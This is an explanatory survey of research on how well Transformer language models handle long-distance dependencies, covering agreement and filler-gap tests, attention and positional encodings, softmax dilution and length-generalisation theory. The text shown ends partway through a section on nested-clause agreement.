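# How well Transformer language models handle long-distance dependencies

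## Long-distance dependencies and how a Transformer connects distant words

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is "are" because its subject, "keys", is plural. The singular noun next to the verb, "cabinet", does not affect the verb's form. Linguists call the link between "keys" and "are" a dependency, and when many words separate the linked words, it is a long-distance dependency. Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting one word after another. They can write grammatical sentences or answer questions about a long document only if their predictions respect such links. Most large language models today are Transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Researchers still disagree about whether Transformers handle dependencies less reliably as the distance grows, and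 whether they cope with distances that did not occur in their training text. The answers affect how far one can trust a model to combine the beginning of a long input with its end.

### Agreement, attractors, fillers and gaps

The example is easy to lengthen. "The keys are" has no words between subject and verb. "The keys to the cabinet are" has three, and "The keys to the cabinet that my aunt inherited from the previous owner are" has eleven. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) points out that grammar sets no upper limit on this distance, because a subject can take any number of modifiers.

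The longer versions also contain more nouns that a reader or a model could mistake for the subject. Such an intervening noun, like "cabinet", is called an attractor. Attractors mislead people too. In experiments from 1991, described in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023), speakers continuing the phrase "the key to the cabinets" often chose "are". Researchers call these errors interference, which is different from an effect of distance. Linzen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. With no nouns in between, its error rate hardly rose as the distance grew to 15 words. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate rose from 0.4% to 6.5% for singular subjects and from 1% to 5.4% for plural ones. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms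 in Neural Language Models* (2021) found a similar pattern in GPT-2, an early Transformer from OpenAI. Adverbs between subject and verb did little harm, but a prepositional phrase with the same number of tokens weakened the preference for the correct verb. An experiment that increases distance by adding nouns therefore cannot separate the effect of distance from interference.

The question "What did she say that he bought?" contains a different kind of dependency. "What" is the object of "bought", but it comes first in the sentence and leaves an empty place after the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. Fillers and gaps also occur in relative clauses ("the bicycle that he bought") and in sentences that put the object first for emphasis ("This bicycle, he bought"), as Desai and Nair (2026) describe in *Filling in the Mechanisms*. A filler and a gap must occur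 together, so "What did she say that he bought a bicycle?" is ungrammatical because it has a filler but no gap.

Dependencies can also cross paragraphs. Suppose a story opens with Mara giving the keys to her brother. Three paragraphs later, she stands at the locked cabinet and decides to telephone her ... The likely next word is "brother", and it would be "neighbour" if a neighbour had received the keys. No rule of grammar connects the two words, but *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (Wilcox, Levy and Futrell, 2019) defines a dependency broadly as "any systematic co-variation between two words", which covers this example.

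### Distance, length and depth

Linear distance is measured in words or tokens, and authors differ over where the count starts. *The Distribution of Dependency Distance and Hierarchical Distance in Contemporary Written Japanese* (2025) describes two conventions. Hudson counted the words between the two linked words, so "keys" and "are" in the cabinet sentence are 3 apart. Ferrer-i-Cancho took the difference between their positions, which is 4.

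Structural distance is the number of clause boundaries between a filler and its gap. In "What did she say yesterday after lunch that he bought?", nine words and one clause boundary separate the two. "What did she say that Tom thinks that he bought?" also has nine words between them, but two boundaries. Wilcox and colleagues varied structural distance by placing zero to four extra clauses between filler and gap. Of the two networks they tested, the larger showed no loss, and the smaller did worse when there were more extra clauses. *Cross-Linguistic Analysis of Memory Load in Sentence Comprehension* (2025) finds that the number of intervening heads (words on which other words depend) predicts human readers' memory load better than the number of words does.

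Sequence length and reasoning depth often change along with dependency distance. Sequence length is the total number of tokens in the input, regardless of where the linked elements are. Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of dependent steps from the evidence to the answer. A small puzzle shows that any of the three can change while the other two stay fixed. For simplicity, the table counts statements instead of tokens.

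| Input | Statements between the "3" and the question | Statements in total | Reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3; p = 5; q = 8. What is a? | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| p = 5; q = 8; a = 3. What is a? | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| r = 2; s = 6; a = 3; p = 5; q = 8. What is a? | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| b = 3; p = 5; a = b. What is a? | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Many experiments do not separate input length from reasoning depth. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) uses a task with chains such as "a = -1; b = -a; c = +b", in which extra links make the input longer and usually the reasoning deeper. The paper explicitly defines a problem's length to include both the number of tokens and the depth of reasoning. Length generalisation, which means handling sequences longer than any in the training data, should also be distinguished from distance generalisation,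 which means handling unfamiliar dependency distances while the sequence length stays the same.

### Predictions, surprisal and minimal pairs

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the models that Michaelov and Arnett (2025) studied in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, for example, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write text, a program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats.

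These probabilities allow researchers to test grammar without asking the model any questions. They usually convert them into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a word has in its context:

$$S(x_i) = -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one word, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is". The model passes if the grammatical version has the lower surprisal.

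Fillers and gaps need a more elaborate comparison, since either can be present or absent. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, use four versions of each sentence:

- (a) I know that he bought a bicycle yesterday.
- (b) I know what he bought a bicycle yesterday.
- (c) I know that he bought yesterday.
- (d) I know what he bought yesterday.

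Versions (b) and (c) are ungrammatical. The test takes the surprisal S of the material after the gap (or after the object that fills it) and computes [S(b) − S(a)] − [S(d) − S(c)]. A clearly positive result means the model's expectations link the filler to the gap, and a result of zero means they do not. Lengthening the phrase between filler and gap by up to twelve words barely changed the result.

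Michaelov and Arnett also used minimal pairs to study how small Transformers learn during training. Early on, the models preferred the more frequent verb form. Next, their choice depended largely on the noun directly before the verb, which led to errors whenever that noun was an attractor. Accuracy rose for all the sentence types only later. Michaelov and Arnett interpret this as learning agreement over longer and longer dependencies, though they describe their analysis as exploratory.

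### Attention and the contrast with recurrent networks

A Transformer represents each token as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, combines the vectors at different positions. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, the network computes three further vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at each position *j*, which gives a large number when the two vectors point in similar directions. It divides the result by the square root of the key's dimension *d*, to keep the scores in a range where training works well. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

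$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

The output at position *i* is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sum in the denominator stops at *i* because a causal language model predicts the next token using only the text so far.

The prediction after "The keys to the cabinet" depends on the vector at the last position, "cabinet". Suppose that the query there has a score of 3 with the key of "keys", 1 with the key of "cabinet" and 0 with the keys of the other three words. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and three 1s, which sum to about 25.8. "Keys" then receives 78% of the weight, "cabinet" about 11% and each of the other words about 4%. The formula has no term for the distance between *i* and *j*, but a longer input adds more terms to the denominator, which can reduce the weight on "keys".

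Each layer of a Transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own queries, keys and values. The 2017 model had 8 heads per layer and 6 layers in the part that generates text. Each layer starts from the results of the one below, so a model can follow a chain. In the last row of the table, for example, one layer can bring the 3 to "a = b", and a later layer can carry it to the question. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Text outside it does not affect the prediction.

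Before Transformers, the usual language model was a recurrent neural network, most often a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the type that Linzen and colleagues and both Wilcox studies tested. An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a single running state. As Choshen and Abend (2019) explain in *Automatically Extracting Challenge Sets for Non-local Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, it discards some information at every step, so information needed later must survive every step in between. In the sentence about the aunt and the previous owner, the plural of "keys" must survive eleven updates before the network predicts "are". A Transformer connects "owner" to "keys" in one attention step.

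Vaswani and colleagues express this as the maximum path length between two positions, which is constant for attention and grows in proportion to the sequence length *n* for a recurrent network. Short paths also help during training. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains that the gradient, the signal used to adjust the network, can pass directly between distant positions and does not weaken through intermediate states. The drawback is that computation grows with the square of the input length in an attention layer, but only in proportion to it in a recurrent layer. Vaswani and colleagues also acknowledged that a weighted average over many positions blurs detail, and they added multiple heads partly to counteract this.

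### Positional encodings

Attention alone does not account for word order, so Transformers use positional encodings to supply this information. Without them, a model that attends to the whole sentence at once would treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as the same collection of words.

The simplest method is a learned encoding. During training, the model learns a vector for each position, which it adds to the token at that position. GPT-3 used this method. Its limitation is that a model trained on 1,024 positions has no vector for position 1,025. The 2017 Transformer used fixed vectors computed from sine and cosine waves, partly in the hope that these would work on longer inputs.

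Su, Lu and colleagues proposed rotary position embedding (RoPE) in *RoFormer* (2021), and Meta later used it in its LLaMA models. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens. If a hundred extra tokens precede the cabinet sentence, the arrows for "keys" and "owner" both turn a hundred steps further, and the angle between them stays the same. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) works through the algebra.

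The pairs turn at different speeds. According to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. It completes a circle after a little more than six tokens, so it cannot by itself distinguish a short distance from a much longer one. With the classic setting, the slowest pair turns by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian per token and takes about 60,000 tokens to complete a circle.

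ALiBi, short for Attention with Linear Biases, builds in an explicit preference for recent text. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), who introduced it in *Train Short, Test Long*, leave the token vectors alone and subtract a penalty from each attention score before the softmax:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i - j)$$

The slope *m* is fixed in advance and differs from head to head. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, halving each time. "Keys" is 11 positions before "owner", so the penalty in the head with slope 1/2 is 5.5, which multiplies the term for "keys" in the softmax by about 0.004. In the head with slope 1/256, the factor is about 0.96, and even at a distance of 1,000 tokens it is about 0.02. Long-distance links therefore depend on the few heads with gentle slopes, unless the query and key match strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

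The last option is to use no positional encoding (NoPE). This works for causal models because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/2 at the second position and 1/100 at the hundredth, so the model can work out the position from this weight. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer of such a model can recover every token's position and that later layers can compute relative distances from those positions. On their small artificial tasks, NoPE generalized better than RoPE or ALiBi to lengths not seen in training.

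### Why should distance matter at all?

Attention can link any two positions in the context window in one step, so there is no obvious reason for a Transformer to do worse on distant links. Choshen and Abend tested this with machine translation. They took German–English sentence pairs with 18 source tokens and reordered every source sentence with the same shuffle, so that neighbouring words ended up far apart. A Transformer with learned position encodings did as well as before, going from 24.81 to 24.87 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation). An LSTM system fell from 22.32 to 19.67. A Transformer with sine and cosine position encodings fell from 25.08 to 23.90, which suggests that this encoding introduced some preference for nearby words.

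However, the shuffling was identical in every sentence, so the models could learn one fixed rearrangement, whereas real dependencies vary in length. The same researchers also collected ordinary sentences in which a word's translation depends on another word some distance away, and Transformers did worse on these as the distance increased.

Transformers may have trouble with long dependencies partly because of the text they learn from. *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (Hill, 2024) argues that Transformers, positional encodings aside, have no built-in bias towards short links, but that long links are rarer in text and rare patterns are harder to learn. In a standard collection of English sentences, 62% of dependencies connect words at most one word apart. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026) calls the tendency to keep related words close together one of the best-supported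 universals in quantitative linguistics. A Transformer that fails on a long dependency may thus have been trained on too few long ones, or its positional encoding may favour recent text. The additional words may also have introduced attractors or extra reasoning steps. Experiments on distance differ mainly in which of these factors they hold constant.

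## What theory and the statistics of text predict about distance

A Transformer can get a long-distance dependency wrong for three reasons. There may be no parameter setting that computes the dependency, in which case the remedy is a new architecture. Such a setting may exist but training does not find it, which calls for a better training procedure. Or training may find a setting that works only at the lengths and distances in the training data, which calls for longer examples or a more suitable inductive bias.

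### The case for overfitting

Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, examined these possibilities on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens that include text, nested arithmetic expressions and images flattened into sequences of pixels. On five of its tasks, a plain Transformer averaged 54% accuracy, while MEGA averaged 86%. MEGA was the best of the rival models built on long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the sequence in which the weights depend on distance.

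Zimerman and Wolf attributed the Transformer's poor results on the benchmark to overfitting, in which it finds solutions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones, after judging two other explanations unlikely. They doubted that the Transformer lacked capacity, because large Transformers fitted the benchmark almost perfectly when the validation data was added to the training data. They also proved that one attention layer with enough heads can reproduce any layer of a state-space model, another family that does well on these tasks. They doubted that training was at fault because attention connects every pair of positions directly and the number of nonlinear steps between two tokens does not grow with their distance.

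To test this, Zimerman and Wolf changed the attention layer in two ways. They multiplied each score by a factor that shrinks exponentially with distance, at a different rate in each head, and they averaged neighbouring attention weights. Average accuracy on the long-range tasks rose from 54% to 74%. They suggest that a preference for nearby text helps with these tasks because successful models assemble distant links from many local ones, layer by layer.

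The diagnosis is plausible for this benchmark, but parts of the argument are weak. Fitting the validation data shows that a Transformer can memorise a finite set of examples, not that it can compute the rule behind them. The case against a training failure relies mostly on reasoning about the architecture, and researchers who studied multi-digit multiplication have since argued that gradient descent misses long-range dependencies in that task. The models were also far smaller than today's language models and were trained on far less data. Accuracy rose steadily as Zimerman and Wolf added training examples, so the problem should ease with scale if their account is right.

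Later theory has also made it harder to separate what a model can express from how it generalises. A Transformer may have one set of weights that solves a task at 100 tokens and another that solves it at 200, but none that solves it at every length. Fitting a model to a fixed benchmark cannot reveal this.

### Softmax dilution

One difficulty with long inputs follows directly from the attention formula. Suppose that one key is relevant to a query and that its score exceeds the scores of the other *n* − 1 keys, all equal, by *a*. The common part of the scores cancels in the softmax, and the relevant key receives the weight

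$$w = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + n - 1}$$

If a token's attention score is 5 higher than the score shared by all the other tokens, softmax gives it *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, times the weight of each other token. That is about 75% of the total weight when there are 49 other tokens, but only about 3% when there are 4,999. Researchers call this effect softmax dilution or attention dilution.

| Keys attended to (*n*) | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 50% | Weight if scores grow with log *n* |
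|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 3.9 | 75% |
| 500 | 23% | 6.2 | 85% |
| 5,000 | 3% | 8.5 | 91% |

The relevant token gets the same attention weight whether it comes just before the query or at the start of the input. Dilution depends on the number of competing tokens, and therefore on sequence length rather than distance. An experiment that inserts text between two linked words increases both distance and sequence length.

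A head can keep its focus by learning larger scores, since the required lead grows only with the logarithm of *n*, as the third column shows. But training does little to push the lead beyond what the training lengths require. A distance penalty such as ALiBi's suppresses irrelevant keys that are far away, but also relevant ones. Threshold relative attention, a more recent design, removes keys that score too low. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposes multiplying all scores by *s* log *n*, where the model learns *s*. The weight is then approximately 1/(1 + *n*<sup>1−sa</sup>), which does not fall as *n* grows if *sa* is at least 1. The last column applies this scaling, with *s* chosen so that the lead is 5 at *n* = 50.

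In practice, competing tokens do not all have the same attention score. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right amount of sharpening depends on how many of them score close to the top. This explains why earlier analyses reached conflicting rules, from √(log *n*) to (log *n*)². *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that heads need different factors, so a single one for all heads is not enough.

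Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to read a query and a collection of 256 documents, then output the code of the document that answers the query. The model named the right document for 95.8% of queries when given 500 documents, but for only 0.2% when given 10,000 (about a million tokens). In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total size of the output shrank by only about a third, because text from irrelevant documents had replaced the relevant text.

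The position count restarts at every document, and the query always sits at position 300, so no document is ever encoded as more than 300 tokens from the query, however large the collection. Encoded distance therefore cannot explain the collapse.

More rivals can hurt through interference as well as dilution, because a larger collection contains more documents that resemble the right one. Gollapudi and colleagues compared their model with a conventional search system that represents each document separately and does not apply a softmax across the collection. That system also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%. Multiplying the scores by a multiple of log *N*, where *N* is the number of documents, brought the language model back to about 17%, and restricting the later layers to a shortlist of 256 documents brought it to 18.8%. Dilution thus accounts for roughly the gap between 0.2% and 20%. The much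 larger drop from 95% to 20% looks like interference, since it also occurs without attention over the collection. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test, close to the search system's result, so its decline is weak evidence for dilution.

Sharpening also does little for tasks that are hard for other reasons. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), logarithmic scaling raised one model's score at 16,000 tokens from 99% to 100% for finding a single planted fact, and from 92% to 98% for finding one among several similar facts. Its score for variable tracking, in which the model must follow chains of assignments like those in the "a = b" puzzle, rose only from 17% to 19%.

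### Long links are rare in text

Long links may also be hard simply because they are rare in text, as Hill argues. In Hill's account, recurrent networks prefer short links, which by definition means they disfavor long ones. A Transformer without positional encodings lacks this preference but loses little, because short links are so common that almost any model learns them. Hill concludes that researchers should now judge new architectures by how they handle rare phenomena.

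Hill argues this but reports no experiment. If the argument is right, a model trained on more long links should do better on them at a fixed sequence length. But softmax dilution should get worse with every competing token added, even for a link the model has seen thousands of times.

Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, dispute the premise that the architecture is neutral. They took small GPT-2 models that had learned only scrambled English and trained them to restore the original sentences. Related words stood closer together in the models' restored sentences than in the originals, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to the architecture. The training data could also explain the result, because every target sentence in the fine-tuning set was ordinary English, in which most related words are close together, and a model unsure of the right order will tend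 to choose a common one. GPT-2 also uses learned positional encodings, which Hill's claim does not cover.

### How fast the dependence between words fades

The rarity argument needs some measure of how much distant words depend on each other. A common one is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one word saves in guessing another *d* positions later:

$$I(d) = \sum_{x,y} p_d(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p_d(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

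Here *p*<sub>d</sub>(*x*, *y*) is the probability of finding words *x* and *y* at distance *d*, and the mutual information *I*(*d*) is zero if the two positions are independent. In natural text, mutual information falls roughly as a power of distance, *I*(*d*) ≈ *C*·*d*<sup>−α</sup>. In *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that α is about 0.5, based on earlier measurements. With that value, mutual information at 1,000 words is a tenth of what it is at 10 words. If it halved every ten words instead, as it might in a simple model where each word depends only on its close neighbours, almost none would remain at 1,000.

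Xie and colleagues use this curve to define an effective dependency distance. One picks a threshold τ, and the effective distance is the largest *d* at which *I*(*d*) still reaches it:

$$D_{\text{eff}}(\tau) = \sup\{d : I(d) \ge \tau\}$$

For prose with α = 0.5, the effective distance is (*C*/τ)², which is finite but depends heavily on the threshold τ. If *C* were 0.1 bits, a threshold of 0.01 would give 100 words and one of 0.001 would give 10,000.

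In tables, tokens can be statistically dependent at any distance. Suppose a table has columns for name, year and price, and is read row by row with one token per cell. Tokens 3, 6 or 3,000 places apart always come from the same column, so if one is a year, the other is too. Xie and colleagues prove that the average mutual information has the same positive value at every multiple of the column count, however long the table. They assume that the values within each column follow one distribution and that the columns' distributions differ.

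They then trained models on questions about tables, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. One 32-billion-parameter model's average score over seven long-input benchmarks rose from 40.1 to 48.4. The infinite effective distance may not explain this gain. A model can identify a cell's column from the row directly above as well as from a row a thousand lines up, so it can use the pattern without looking far. But many of the training questions require the model to find and combine cells from distant rows, and mutual information does not measure that.

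The same limitation applies to prose. A text about cabinets mentions cabinets repeatedly, which raises the mutual information between distant words even when no particular word depends on an earlier one.

### Cutting and scrambling the distant context

A more direct method is to alter the distant part of a text and see how much worse a model's predictions become. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal et al., 2018) found that an LSTM used about 200 tokens of context, but that word order hardly mattered beyond the most recent 50. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun et al., 2021) found that for Transformers built for long inputs, text more than 2,000 tokens back improved the prediction of only a small set of tokens, such as those the model could copy. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) found that shuffling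 the words within distant sentences, or deleting everything except the nouns, removed less than 15% of the information the model could use. These models seemed to get little from distant text beyond its topic and vocabulary.

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two openly available Transformers from 2024 and 2023, using ten collections of text and speech in seven languages. For each document, Barenholtz measured how well the model predicted a stretch of 30 tokens as the preceding context grew in steps from nothing to 1,024 tokens. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, which is lower when predictions are better. Barenholtz also took each measurement with the same context tokens in random order. The difference shows how much the order of the words contributes beyond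 the words themselves.

This contribution fell roughly in proportion to 1/*d*, with an average exponent of 1.04, and was still measurable near 1,000 tokens. The stretch from 100 to 1,000 tokens back contains ten times as many tokens as the stretch from 10 to 100, but each matters about a tenth as much, so the two stretches contribute about equally in total. Distant text is therefore important collectively even though each distant word contributes little, which roughly matches the premise of the rarity argument.

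Some of the older findings still hold. Shuffling the order of whole sentences mattered mostly within about the last 100 tokens. The effect of scrambling the words in one distant stretch, with everything nearer left intact, faded faster than 1/*d*. Barenholtz also removed earlier sentences one at a time. About 90% of the sentences within the last 32 tokens helped the prediction, compared with 55% to 60% of those beyond 500 tokens. If removal changed the prediction at random, half of the sentences would appear to help, so the signal from any single distant sentence is faint.

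Barenholtz's controls cast doubt on simpler versions of the test. When the input was random tokens, with nothing to learn from context, perplexity still fell as the context grew, along a curve much like the one for real text. A rise in perplexity when a text is cut can therefore suggest long-range dependence where none exists. The comparison with scrambled text gave a result near zero on the random sequences. However, both models are Transformers, and if Transformers underuse distant text, the measured curve falls faster than the dependence in the language itself.

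Truncation tests that use questions instead of word prediction avoid the perplexity problem. *LooGLE v2* (2025) kept the beginning and end of each document and cut out the middle. Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.0 with 16,000 tokens left and 24.2 with 128,000, so it made some use of the middle. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) examines why cutting the input lowers scores. It tested models including Anthropic's Claude Opus on BABILong, a benchmark that buries simple facts in long filler text. On questions that need one fact, with 32,000 tokens of filler, Opus scored at least 0.95 on the full input. Cutting the input to a quarter of its length without regard to content reduced the score to 0.30, while deleting filler first to reach the same length left it at 0.95. The drop came from deleting the fact itself, and the long input had not hurt the model on this easy task.

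### Which links carry over to longer inputs

If a prediction depends on only a few earlier tokens, a model might learn the link on short inputs and apply it to long ones. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove a theorem of this kind. In plain terms, a model that fits short sequences well enough also predicts well on longer ones, under the following conditions:

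- **Sparsity.** The answer depends on a fixed number *k* of tokens, whatever the length of the sequence. All other tokens are random background, drawn independently of each other.
- **Locality.** The *k* relevant tokens lie within a window of fixed size, and the model considers only groups of tokens that fit in that window. The longest training sequences are at least four times as long as the window.
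- **Relative position.** Moving the whole group of relevant tokens along the sequence does not change their attention score.
- **Realisability.** Some model in the class under study has an error of at most δ at every length.
- **Coverage.** The relevant tokens occur in broadly similar places in short and long sequences.

The models are idealised and score groups of *k* tokens at once in a single attention step, whereas a real Transformer would use several layers. Golowich and colleagues show that the conclusion can fail if any one of the main conditions is missing.

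The locality condition matters most for distance, because it requires the relevant tokens to stay as close together as they were in training, however long the sequence grows. The theorem therefore guarantees generalisation to longer sequences but leaves open whether models generalise to longer distances. Golowich and colleagues extend it with position coupling, which gives linked tokens the same position number. To reverse a string, for example, the input tokens are numbered 1 to *L* and the output tokens *L* down to 1, so each output token has the same number as its source. This renumbering removes the distance but requires knowing the links in advance.

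The guarantee is also loose. With training lengths up to *L* and test length *L̄*, the error is at most δ·*L*·*L̄*² times two coverage factors, which in the simplest case equal *L* and *L̄*. In that case, training on up to 100 tokens and testing on 1,000 gives a bound of 10¹³·δ. The bound is therefore informative only if some model fits the task almost perfectly, though Golowich and colleagues did not try to tighten it.

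Their experiments support the emphasis on sparsity. They trained small Transformers to compute the parity of *k* marked bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) in sequences of 20 to 50 tokens. Models trained with up to eight marked bits remained nearly perfect at 500 tokens, but failed quickly when the test contained more marked bits than the training data. The training used PoSE, which gives different parts of a short sequence position numbers far apart, so the encoded distances in the test were not entirely new.

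For natural text, Golowich and colleagues trained a model on 64 tokens at a time, again using PoSE, and tested it on 128. Its perplexity fell from 17.6 with 64 tokens of context to 14.7 with 128, close to the 14.5 of a model trained on 128. Adding just five selected tokens from the older half gave most of this improvement. This seems to conflict with Barenholtz's finding that influence is spread over many sentences, but Barenholtz studied spans of about 1,000 tokens rather than 128. Golowich and colleagues also selected the five tokens by checking which ones raised the probability of the correct next token, which makes it easier for influence to look concentrated in a few tokens.

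Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, study which tasks Transformers trained on short inputs can also solve on longer ones. They consider an idealised training procedure that, among all Transformers that solve a task up to length *n*/2, picks one of the simplest. They prove that for large enough *n* this Transformer also works up to length *n* if a single algorithm of a certain form solves the task at every length. The algorithm can use exact positions only within a fixed window or in a repeating pattern, and must find tokens beyond the window by their content. The guarantee covers any task that can be solved, under the same limits on position, by a program in C-RASP, a small programming language whose main operation is counting how many earlier positions have some property.

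Such a program exists for majority voting and for checking that brackets balance, but not for parity. Adding long numbers and copying strings with repeated symbols also have no such program, because an algorithm of the permitted form can carry only an amount of information proportional to log *N* from the first half of an input to the second. Copying an arbitrary string of 1,000 zeros and ones requires carrying 1,000 bits, while log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

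One of the failures directly involves distance. In this task, a lamp is switched on, switched off, or left alone at each step, and the model must say whether it is on at the end. The answer depends only on the last switch, but any number of uneventful steps can follow it. Counting how often the lamp went on and off does not determine which came last. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program solves the task, and Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols failed at lengths of 101 to 150. An LSTM handles it easily, since it only has to keep its state until the next switch. So a link can satisfy the sparsity condition and still fail to extend to longer sequences if the right token is identified by being the most recent of its type.

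Huang and colleagues tested 17 simple pattern-checking tasks of this sort. They found programs for 13, on which Transformers generalised, and proved that none exists for the other four, on which Transformers failed. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) replaced the search for programs with an algorithm that decides whether one exists for any given regular language (a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise). The answer is hard to guess by eye. For example, strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" look much like strings built from "ab" and "aabb", but Transformers generalise to longer strings for only one of the two patterns.

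The theory does not estimate how large *n* must be. It also multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, which removes the dilution of attention over long inputs by assumption. Its proofs cover only learned positional encodings and NoPE, so they do not apply to ALiBi, whose penalty favours the more recent of two equal candidates.

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the predictions hold for large models trained on ordinary text, using four Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. On strings of up to 50 tokens, the models copied repeated symbols almost perfectly, though the theory would not predict this at longer lengths. When the models copied meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens, they made errors. These began mainly at tokens that were followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph,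 where the model had to tell several earlier occurrences apart. Every token in a copy is equally far from its source, so distance cannot explain why the errors began at those tokens and not at others.

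## Sentence tests of agreement, fillers and gaps, and nested clauses

Unlike the copying test, which kept the distance between a token and its source fixed, grammar tests usually vary the distance between two linked words. Researchers take one kind of link, lengthen the text between the words, and check whether the model still picks the right form. Lengthening a sentence usually also adds nouns, clauses or rare constructions, and most of the disagreement about these tests is over which of these additions causes the model's errors.

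### How the tests vary distance

The basic tool is the minimal pair, a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical version, and guessing would give about 50%. Some researchers compare the probabilities of only the critical word, such as "are" and "is", and others compare those of the whole sentences.

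An accuracy far below 50% on one type of sentence indicates that the model is following a misleading cue, such as an attractor or a strong general preference for one verb form. If the model simply could not identify the subject and guessed, it would be right about half the time on a test with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects.

Studies often vary distance by using a sentence template with an optional part. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), which tests language models with and without image input, puts zero to three phrases such as "near the cabinets" between subject and verb, with 700 sentence pairs at each length. Each phrase adds about three words and an attractor, a noun whose number is opposite to the subject's, so the template cannot separate the effect of distance from that of interference. This does not affect the study's own aims, which include testing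 whether models apply agreement to invented nouns like "wug".

### Three extra words in a nested clause

The best-known failure of Transformers on agreement comes from sentences with one clause inside another. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, used two designs:

- Short-nested: "The keys that the man holds are ..."
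- Long-nested: "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ..."

Each sentence contains an outer link between "keys" and "are" and an inner link between "man" and "holds". No words separate "man" from "holds" in the short design, and three do in the long one. The outer link spans four words in the short design and seven in the long one. Every noun varied in number, so some sentences had a singular "man" between plural "keys" and plural "cabinets".

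The study tested eight Transformers: four sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of RoBERTa (a model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it), and two small Italian models. The baseline was an English LSTM. On the short design, the English Transformers were close to perfect on the inner link. The largest GPT-2 was also close to perfect on the outer link, where the three smaller ones had error rates of at most 20%. The LSTM's error rate on the outer link was above 20% in every condition.

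On the long design, accuracy on the inner link fell below chance. In the GPT-2 models this happened only when a singular noun stood between two plural ones. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", for example, they mostly preferred "hold" to the correct "holds". The RoBERTa models and the LSTM also fell below chance when a plural noun stood between two singular ones. The Italian models were already below chance on the outer link of the short design, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that they were undertrained and drew little from their results.

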